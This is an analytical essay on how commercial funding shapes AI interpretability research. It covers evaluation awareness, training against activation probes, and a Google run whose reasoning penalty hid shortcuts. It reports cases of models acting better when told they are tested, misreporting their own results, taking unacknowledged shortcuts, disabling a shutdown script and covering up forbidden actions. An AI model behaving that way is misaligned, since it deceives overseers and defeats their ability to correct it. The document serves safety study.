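A small experiment from November 2026 shows how a test can lose its value when a model is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them into a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%).

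A test labeled as a test would therefore have understated Fable 5.2's cheating almost fivefold. The findings come from one task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. Some of the cheating was also hard to see in the text. When automated graders flagged certain attempts, peralice at first took these for false alarms because the model's account of its solution seemed honest, but the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

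Six months earlier, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, had argued that a model that can both deceive people and recognise a test could look harmless to an evaluator and act differently in use. It added that more capable models will probably hide this recognition better. Apollo concluded that evaluators should assume test recognition affects any black-box result, and that they need enough access to detect and counteract it.

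Apollo's clearest numbers come from its own work with OpenAI's o3. When researchers deleted the parts of o3's written reasoning that mentioned being evaluated, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that the model's belief about being tested changed its behaviour. The researchers edited only text, so they didn't need to inspect or change the model's internals, though they did need more access than customers of a closed model usually get.

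The case for examining a model's internals depends on the model recognizing things without saying so. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's tools for reading activations found unspoken signs of such recognition at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for spoken signs. If the tools are right, an evaluator who read only the text would have missed most of it. Apollo adds that activations are harder to suppress through training than outputs are, but gives no measurements for this.

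Apollo wants outside evaluators to get activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. If a developer's own staff steer a model away from representing a situation as a test, Apollo also wants outsiders to be able to do so, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need this ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models already lists activations among the things that in-house evaluators may need. Apollo thinks isolated computing environments can protect the developer's secrets.

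Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from wider access, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is stronger here than for bias audits, because realistic job applications revealed the bias in hiring models well enough, and nobody has suggested that those models detected audits and behaved better during them. Customers would also gain if parity made safety reports more trustworthy, but everyone who uses the model would share the benefit, so no single customer has much reason to pay for it.

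### Faults that customers can't check for

Suppose a product gives 100 million answers a year, 2% of which contain an invented fact. A vendor that halves the rate prevents a million bad answers a year. The customer can confirm this by checking samples of 10,000 answers, in which the number of bad ones should fall from about 200 to about 100. Another vendor offers to find a concealed fault that appears in one answer in ten million, or about ten a year. A sample of 10,000 has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing one example, so even a customer who dreads that fault can't easily tell whether the second vendor has done anything.

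Some buyers do care about rare failures. A bank that lets AI agents make payments could lose millions from a single failure, which may be why Barclays is studying ways to detect a risky action before the agent takes it. But a bank can describe a bad payment in advance, and it is much harder to write a contract for finding a fault that neither the buyer nor the seller can describe.

The best tool can also differ between commercial and safety work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons from open models as safety tools. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a company with labels should buy the classifier. The same neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted in fine-tuned models, a task where the auditor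 would have no labels.

The same study tested public models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A buyer who pays for a low score on a test of hazardous knowledge gets one either way. Somebody could later find a way to recover hidden knowledge, but a company whose model has already passed the test has little incentive to look for it.

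An essay called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* turns this into an objection to baseline tests in general. Work that reads internals costs more than work that doesn't, and if researchers judge both by the same results, the projects that continue will be the ones that beat a black-box method, not the ones that produced understanding. This is a fair warning about how to distribute research money, because a young method might perform worse than prompting for years before it becomes the only one that works on a model that hides things.

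Such methods should still be compared with others, because otherwise researchers would have no way to notice that a method was never going to work. Researchers could compare them with a black-box auditor on the harder job, such as finding a planted aim that the model has learned to deny. Anthropic's audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 came close to this. Customers have little reason to pay for such comparisons, since the faults are artificial.

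### Does understanding speed up AI?

If interpretability helps companies build stronger models sooner, it could leave less time to make them safe. Commercial funding would increase this risk, because companies pay for findings that improve their products.

One experiment shows that the same tool can serve both buyers and safety. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to detect when a model has in effect settled on its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. This matters for safety because a monitor that reads the text would not be following the model's actual reasoning. Using the probe to stop the model early and have it answer also saved up to 68% of the tokens, with little loss of accuracy. At the maximum saving, the same computing power would answer about three times as many questions (1 / 0.32 ≈ 3). How often models keep writing in this way depends on the difficulty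 of the question, so most savings would be smaller.

There is some evidence that interpretability has also influenced model design. Research on induction heads, parts of a network that continue a repeated pattern, supplied toy tasks for testing models. In 2022, the designers of H3, a faster alternative to standard language models, used these tasks to find out what their architecture lacked. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to steer training itself. Even the reward-hacking probes could speed up AI progress, since a company that removes broken tasks from training will probably get a more capable model.

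The opposing argument is that these contributions are small compared with everything else that improves AI. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) notes that standard machine learning on the strongest models focuses on outward behaviour and rarely examines what happens inside. Models made enormous progress that way. Sparse autoencoders, interpretability research's largest investment for several years, performed worse than simpler methods at both classification and control, so they are unlikely to have sped up AI much.

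That defence weakens as the research improves. People who say that interpretability will soon let engineers find and repair any fault can't also say that it will hardly help them build stronger models. They can say that the particular improvements it brings are worth having. A model that cheats less is in a sense more capable, but it is also easier to trust, and a company that uses probes to cut its computing bill may spend the savings on serving more customers rather than on building a stronger model.

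On this evidence, interpretability has probably sped up AI slightly so far. The risk of speeding it up seems greater when customers choose the work. A safety team that found a way to cut token use by 68% might hesitate to publish it, but a vendor would put it in the product.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The largest research teams with a safety mission have moved towards quick, measurable projects. If commerce alone shaped the field, they should have kept doing long-term work while vendors took up the quick projects.

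Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in its essay that complete reverse-engineering, or working out everything a network does, was no longer its main goal. Each project now starts from something that would help highly capable AI go well, such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. The team then picks a *proxy task*, a measurable job on today's models that would show progress towards that goal. The researchers try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and build something new only when those fail.

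Their investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the approach. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation there, without examining any activations.

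The group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers could only speculate why, because those models are closed.

The team says it made the change because its members were disappointed with the progress of reverse-engineering, including their own, and because most existing techniques struggled with large models that act over many steps. They also want results within about ten years, and give extra weight to work that would be useful within two to five, in case highly capable AI arrives that soon. In an interview with Wiblin for the organisation 80,000 Hours, the team's leader, Neel Nanda, said that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

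In the essay, the researchers deny that they needed to prove themselves useful to Google and say they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact. People seldom admit to commercial pressure, so the denial alone proves little, but their choice of problems supports it. A team focused on helping Google sell products would be unlikely to choose hidden goals and recognition of tests. The researchers also distinguish their work from applied interpretability, where the goal is a present use such as monitoring for misuse. They treat such uses only as a way to check that they have learned something.

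Still, a product team would probably choose the same working methods. It would want cheap tools and a measurable result, and would drop a project that showed no promise. The essay recommends trying probes early, and Google has put them into Gemini products.

What the team gave up matters for safety. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that networks contain some readable structure, which explains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules that also affect performance. They attribute the field's successes to the readable part and are comfortable ignoring the rest or putting an upper limit on its effects. A customer can usually ignore the messy part too, but a rare fault could easily come from it. A safety researcher who wants to estimate what a method misses would need that upper limit, and the essay doesn't say how to find it.

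A critic of the essay replied that the most important discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to forecast the effects of their theories and finish within ten years. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. They think too many researchers already prefer such work.

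### Anthropic's shorter horizon

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. According to Lindsey, the team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing basic research on how models think and how training shapes them.

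Lindsey's main reason is that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He cites Claude Mythos 5.2 and also OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes monitors that read activations more urgent. His second reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and somebody has to find out why and explain it to the public.

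Neither reason is about revenue. But Anthropic's customers don't want a coding agent that breaks into strangers' computers, and they want an explanation when one does, so the investigations would be commercially useful even if nobody at the company feared a catastrophe. The same was true at OpenAI, where the breaches of summer 2026 led to the talks with Goodfire that The Information reported.

So present-day safety needs are much like commercial ones, at least in timing and methods. Both are best met by monitors that use little enough compute to run all the time and investigations that finish while the model is still in use. The two differed more when the faults that safety researchers feared were hypothetical and customers were complaining about invented references.

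The agreement has limits. A team with an 18-month horizon can build a monitor for unspoken intentions, but it will struggle to show that the monitor catches them all. Commerce may also have caused both shifts indirectly. The teams shortened their horizons because AI is advancing quickly, partly due to competition for customers. Without that competition, they might have had another decade for reverse-engineering.

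### Who still funds full reverse-engineering

Gao (2025) still defends full reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days after Google DeepMind's essay. Gao compares it to using a proper debugger, which exposes mistaken assumptions all at once, and compares the alternatives to adding print statements, which each reveal a little and may leave the programmer with a wrong picture. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works can predict when it will stop working, which matters if future AI differs greatly from today's.

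Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI giving a personal view, offers some evidence of progress. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao and colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they did so by training new models designed to have few connections, so the comparison is not quite fair, and the technique can't yet be used on the strongest models.

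One reply to Gao is that full understanding is impossible in principle, because a model contains too much detail for one person to hold in mind. Someone who studies only the part relevant to a question must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns the answer, which again requires knowing the whole model. Gao concedes that full understanding may be impossible. By the strictest measures he can think of, every existing method scores zero, so researchers have to use weaker measures to see any progress.

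*Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that 100 to 200 people do this work full time. The people it lists include Gao at OpenAI, Chris Olah at Anthropic, Lee Sharkey, who is now at Goodfire, and David Bau of Northeastern University, which hosts the publicly funded system for studying large open models. Money for the work therefore comes from AI companies, venture investors and taxpayers.

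Goodfire's place on that list suggests that commerce doesn't always drive out basic research. Its investors are paying for studies of what neurons do and of how to split a network's weights into simple parts, while Google DeepMind's team, which puts safety first, has stopped aiming at full understanding. Venture investors can wait for an uncertain result if success would be valuable enough. But they need it to become a product eventually, and they can change their minds sooner than a public funder can.

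Some steps towards full understanding have no foreseeable product. Gao hopes first for a completely understood version of GPT-1, a 2018 language model, and expects it to teach researchers how to understand GPT-2. No customer would pay to use either model now, so funding for that work has to come from people who want the knowledge for its own sake or expect to need it for a much more dangerous model.

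## Using a model's internals to train it

A company that can detect a fault from its model's activations can train the model until the signal disappears, or it can keep the signal out of training and use it to check other repairs. A customer whose product invents facts wants the fault trained away, but training against the signal can make it useless to a safety assessor, who needs it as a check.

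### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire calls its approach *intentional design*. In a February 2026 essay, *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, complains that developers train a model, test it, adjust the training and start again, without knowing what any single example taught it. He wants to use interpretability tools to see what a model is about to learn from an example, and then let it learn only the part developers want.

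In the essay's illustration, a model trains on texts that do simple arithmetic in pirate speech. It gets better at arithmetic and also starts to talk like a pirate all the time. For each text, training computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's numbers to make that text more likely. Goodfire divides this up using a sparse autoencoder. The share belonging to one feature is the average, over all tokens, of

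f × (v·g),

where *f* is how active the feature is, *v* is its direction and *g* is the gradient at that point in the network. If an arithmetic feature has f = 2 and v·g = 0.3, and a pirate feature has f = 3 and v·g = 0.4, their shares are 0.6 and 1.2, so the text would strengthen pirate speech twice as much as arithmetic. In Goodfire's real example, the text also strengthened features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So".

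Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because pirate speech still improves the model's fit to the training text and the model learns another way to produce it. McGrath's principle is "not fighting backprop" (backprop is the procedure that computes gradients). A method should leave the model an acceptable way to fit its training data instead of blocking the only one. Goodfire's current techniques can do this for relatively simple behaviours.

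McGrath concedes that a developer could solve the pirate problem in other ways, such as by collecting plain solutions to the same sums. Intentional design has more to offer where good behaviour is hard to check, and Goodfire's first full demonstration dealt with invented facts.

### Features as rewards, step by step

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) gave Google's open model Gemma-3-12B questions that call for long factual answers. As in Obeso and colleagues' study, a stronger model, here Gemini 2.5 Pro, searched the web and marked each claim in the answers as supported or invented. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims in the text and another to estimate whether a claim is invented.

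When the second probe flags a claim, the system opens a separate exchange and asks the model to keep the claim, retract it or correct it. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply. Having Gemini search the web again to produce one would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained two more probes to imitate Gemini's verdicts on retractions and corrections. They multiplied the probe's score by scores for readability and relevance, which the original Gemma assigned by reading the text, so an unreadable reply scored almost zero however high the probe's score. Over 360 steps, training adjusted the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

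The reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed replies written by the model being trained. Changes in the trained model's own activations therefore could not raise its reward unless its text changed too.

The researchers report 58% fewer invented facts. For every 100 facts the original model invents, the trained model invents 90 without corrections. Inserting its corrections into the answer as it writes prevents another 35, apparently because the model becomes more cautious after its errors are marked. The corrections themselves resolve another 13, leaving 42. This result also requires the system to write 32 candidate replies to each flagged claim and choose among them using the reward probes.

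The trained model achieved a 31% reduction when its corrections stayed out of the answer. The untrained Gemma did about as well with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. A customer could thus get roughly half of the benefit from a monitor, without using the model's internals in training.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. This cost comparison doesn't show whether rewards from Gemini would have produced a better model. The probes did beat a cheap black-box method, which was to prompt Gemma itself to rate replies from 1 to 10. When the researchers used each method to choose among the same 256 replies, the probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often.

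### Whether the probes still worked

Prasad and colleagues thought the reward probes might stop working on the trained model, because training had optimized against them. They used the probes to pick the best of 32 replies, first using the frozen copy's activations and then the trained model's. Gemini judged the two sets of chosen replies equally successful, though the comparison used only one training run.

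The probes that detect invented facts also still worked on the trained model. Between 85 and 88% of their flags were correct, and they caught 56 to 61% of the invented facts. This is weaker evidence about training against a detector, since the researchers never rewarded the model for evading these particular probes.

They also checked that the model had not improved its score in an easier way, such as avoiding errors by saying less. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a fall from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

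These are good checks, and most of them depend on Gemini, which could look up the facts without reading Gemma's activations. Gemini's errors are a limitation because the researchers used the same procedure for labelling and evaluation, although they also audited samples by hand. A larger difficulty is that nobody can search the web to find out whether a model has a hidden aim, so developers might have no way to tell that a probe had stopped detecting that kind of fault.

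The frozen copy may also be less useful for detecting hidden aims, because it processes only the text that the trained model writes. It can analyze that text unusually well with little compute, which is enough to catch a false date. But if the trained model had an aim that left no trace in its text, the developers would have to read the trained model's own activations, and basing rewards on those would bring back the danger that the frozen copy was meant to avoid.

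### The objection

AI safety researchers have a nickname for rewarding a model according to what an interpretability tool reads in it: "the most forbidden technique". Satya Benson used it in *goodfire and training on interpretability*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong the day after Goodfire's essay appeared. The objection has four premises:

1. A detector responds to a sign of a fault, not to the fault itself.
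2. Training against the detector rewards anything that removes the sign, even if the fault stays.
3. For some faults, losing the sign is easier to learn than losing the fault.
4. Once the sign has gone, developers have no other reliable way to find the fault.

Goodfire's own probes missed around two-fifths of the invented facts, which shows that detectors respond to signs of invention. Every measure that developers train on is likewise a stand-in for what they want, as Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. People accept this when the stand-in is the model's behaviour, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals. He thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

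Research on evasion has shown that detectors which read activations can fail while the behaviour they are meant to detect continues. Goodfire's result shows that this doesn't always happen. For invented facts, under moderate training, improving its answers was apparently easier for the model than evading the probes. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change this.

One participant in the discussion of Nanda's essay gave the best argument for the last premise. A developer who trains against bad behaviour can still look for its causes in the model's written reasoning, and one who also trains against the reasoning can still look at the internals. After training against the internals, the developer has nothing further back to look at. Nanda replied that there are many ways to read the internals, so activation oracles may still work if simple probes stop working, and a probe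 for one concept may fail while probes for others still work.

### What a pass is worth

The loss of evidence can be calculated. Say that half of 200 models have a dangerous fault, and that a detector catches 80% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Of the 100 faulty models, 20 pass. Of the 100 sound models, 95 pass. The chance that a model that passes is faulty is

20 / (20 + 95) ≈ 0.17.

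An assessor who started with even odds has learned a lot, but a 17% risk would still be far too high if the fault were dangerous.

Suppose the developers then train the models that failed until they all pass. If the training repaired the 80 faulty models that the detector caught, 20 of the 200 models are still faulty, and the risk is 10%. If it only taught those 80 to pass, all 100 faulty models are still faulty, and the risk is 50%. The detector gives the same result in both cases, so the developers can't use it to tell which one happened.

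Training against the detector could still be worthwhile. It would have to repair about 65 of the 80 models to reduce the risk to 17%, the level the assessor could have achieved by rejecting every model that failed. The developers would then have 200 usable models instead of 115, but they would need other evidence that the repairs were real.

The customer has that evidence for invented facts, because it can check a sample of answers. If it lost the probe, it would lose a cheap monitor but could still find the fault in other ways. Most faults that customers complain about are like this. Reward hacking is a harder case. Nanda thinks training against it might damage developers' ability to detect deception in general, but he is less worried about training a model to write cleaner code or adapt to a user's culture.

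### Google's accidental penalty

Training can remove the signs of a fault while the fault gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

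Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives more detail. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. The 61% is the drop in how often the model's reasoning used words associated with shortcuts, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

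If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. Those the model didn't acknowledge roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while those it did acknowledge fell only from 888 to about 801. Anyone who judged the training by the model's vocabulary would have seen a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse.

This supports the premise that training can remove the sign of a fault more easily than the fault itself, but it doesn't show how often that would happen with activations. A model can leave a word out of its reasoning and still take the shortcut, but it can't so easily do without an activation that it uses to decide on the shortcut. However, a probe may read an activation that accompanies the shortcut without contributing to it, like the feature for green in the earlier example, which had no effect on the answer. Training could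 remove such an activation as easily as a word.

Goodfire's experiment also differs from Google's in what the detector scored. Goodfire's reward probes scored the correction itself, using a frozen copy of the model, and a correction they score as true has a fair chance of being true. Google's penalty applied to the model's account of its work, and an account that mentions nothing dishonest is weak evidence that the work is honest.

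Google found the silent shortcuts because it could examine the finished solutions. It now cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning. Most developers have no comparable experience with internals, because few have trained on activations.

### What Goodfire intends and what it sells

Much of the February dispute was about business. Critics feared that Goodfire would sell AI companies a way to train their strongest models against interpretability tools, and that the companies would use it before anyone knew how it affected those tools. They doubted that investors could recover their money any other way.

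McGrath replied on LessWrong that he would endorse such training in a risky setting, such as training a leading model, only with a strong solution to the problem of testing afterwards. He said that Goodfire would not work on self-improving superintelligence. He also thought the leading AI companies were highly unlikely to be its main customers, because there are very few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and a company that paid a large sum would have every reason to learn the technique and do without Goodfire. The host of *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with McGrath and Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, reports that both accept their methods are immature and probably unsuitable for today's leading models.

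McGrath would not rule out doing business with those companies. Goodfire might want to sell them monitors for models in use, or limited techniques, such as one for reducing invented facts. He also wanted to be free to provide a safe training method if Goodfire ever found one.

Nanda also doubted that selling to the leading companies would work, and guessed that none would pay more than about $25 million for something it could rediscover. He thought firms fine-tuning open models would be better customers. Those firms do less dangerous work, and many have models with faults they can check for by sampling outputs.

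Later events have not settled the matter. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire in the summer of 2026, and Goodfire's researchers now monitor and debug training runs for OpenAI, so a leading company did become a partner within the year. Monitoring a training run doesn't require rewarding the model for what the monitor finds. But the podcast Latent Space, summarising an interview with Goodfire's staff, describes changing models after their initial training as the "first big wedge" for the business. The targets it lists include reward hacking and sycophancy, which a safety assessor would also want to detect.

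Nanda expected practical obstacles to delay any harm, because AI companies' training software is complicated and hard to change. A participant in the discussion replied that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most, and Nanda agreed that this version was easier than he had suggested. If adoption is that easy, the companies' caution matters more, and another critic had little faith in it. He expected companies to use any method that seemed to solve reward hacking unless someone had already shown that it made models conceal things. He thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

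### Keeping one detector out of training

McGrath mainly proposes training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. Training tools have to be fast, so probes and sparse autoencoders would suit. Tests before release can be slow and expensive, so developers could reserve activation oracles for them, along with AI agents that investigate a model's internals at length. He describes all such remedies as hypothetical for now.

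Once all 200 models have learned to pass the first detector, a second one can show whether the training repaired the faulty models. If the training repaired every faulty model that the old detector caught, 20 faulty models remain, and a new detector with the same error rates flags 16 of them and 9 sound models, or 25 in total. If the training repaired nothing, the new detector flags 80 faulty models and 5 sound ones, or 85 in total, so the assessor can easily distinguish the two cases.

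Learning to pass the old detector may also help a model pass the new one, which would make the new detector less reliable. If its catch rate falls from 80% to 40% and all 100 faulty models remain, it flags only 45 of the 200 models. An assessor who still assumed an 80% catch rate would estimate that about 47 were faulty, fewer than half the true number. McGrath acknowledges a limit of this kind, because many current tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts. He expects more flexible tools, such as activation oracles, to make better tests, but these have the least evidence behind them so far. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, an activation oracle gave no benefit beyond reading the transcript.

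Even a detector that never enters training can wear out. If developers change the training and try again every time a model fails, the detector is influencing the result after all. Each faulty version has a 20% chance of passing. If ten versions all keep the fault and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

An assessor needs to know how many versions failed before one passed. A developer could also have an outsider run the final test and report only once, but would then learn less about what to repair.

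Nanda is more worried about training methods that retrain a probe regularly, for example every 100 steps, than about those that keep it fixed. A model that learns to avoid detection by one fixed probe may still be readable by a new one, but if it has to get past each new probe in turn, it may end up with activations that no probe can read. Nanda thinks regular retraining would probably also make the method work better, so a company that judges the method by the resulting product has a reason to choose the version more likely to make the model's activations unreadable.

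Researchers disagree about whether using a probe only as a reward, as Goodfire did, is less concerning than letting gradients pass through it. Nanda thinks it is, because the model gets no direct information about how to change its activations. Another participant thought it might be worse, because a model could learn to avoid probes in general instead of learning a trick that works on one.

### Shaping the lesson instead of punishing the sign

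The other main remedy is to change what is easiest for a model to learn, so that it never picks up the fault. This avoids training against a detector. In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Nanda helped develop, researchers remove an unwanted concept's direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the training examples without using that concept.

Emergent misalignment shows why this might work. A model can fit examples of insecure code by learning only to write such code, or by becoming a generally malicious character. If developers make the malicious character harder to use, the model can learn the narrower behavior instead with little loss in performance. The intervention only has to outweigh the model's tendency to learn one rather than the other. A penalty is much harder to make work when the fault is the only good way to score well, because training then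 rewards every way around the penalty. Nanda says the technique seems to work to some extent.

Benson wondered whether choosing among parts of a gradient escapes the objection. One reply was that it does only if developers can correctly interpret every part, and they can't. The model would then learn whatever the training data reward through the parts that nobody understood. That seems right about Goodfire's deleted pirate directions, where the data still required pirate speech. It is less convincing about emergent misalignment, where the data don't require the fault. Developers may not need to understand the whole network if an acceptable lesson is available and slightly easier to learn than the fault.

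The AI researcher Steven Byrnes partly defended the wider idea. He argued that people seem to have an inborn reward that responds to what they believe as well as what they see, since they can be pleased to think that a distant friend is happy. This compassion usually lasts a lifetime, so rewarding an internal state doesn't always teach the learner to cheat. Byrnes thought some ways of connecting interpretability to rewards would be very useful and others would make matters worse, but that nobody had a good theory of the difference. He doubted that Goodfire was working on such a theory.

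Experiments could answer some of these questions before there is a theory. Nanda wants to know whether a new probe works on a model that trained against an old one, whether activation oracles still work when probes fail, and how much harder a probe is to defeat when the model gets no gradients through it. He considers this a high priority and thinks a junior researcher could do some of it. He adds that a case against the training would have to show that a detector had failed, and also that either the fault remained or the lost detector had been good enough to matter. He doesn't yet trust any lie detector that reads a model's internals.
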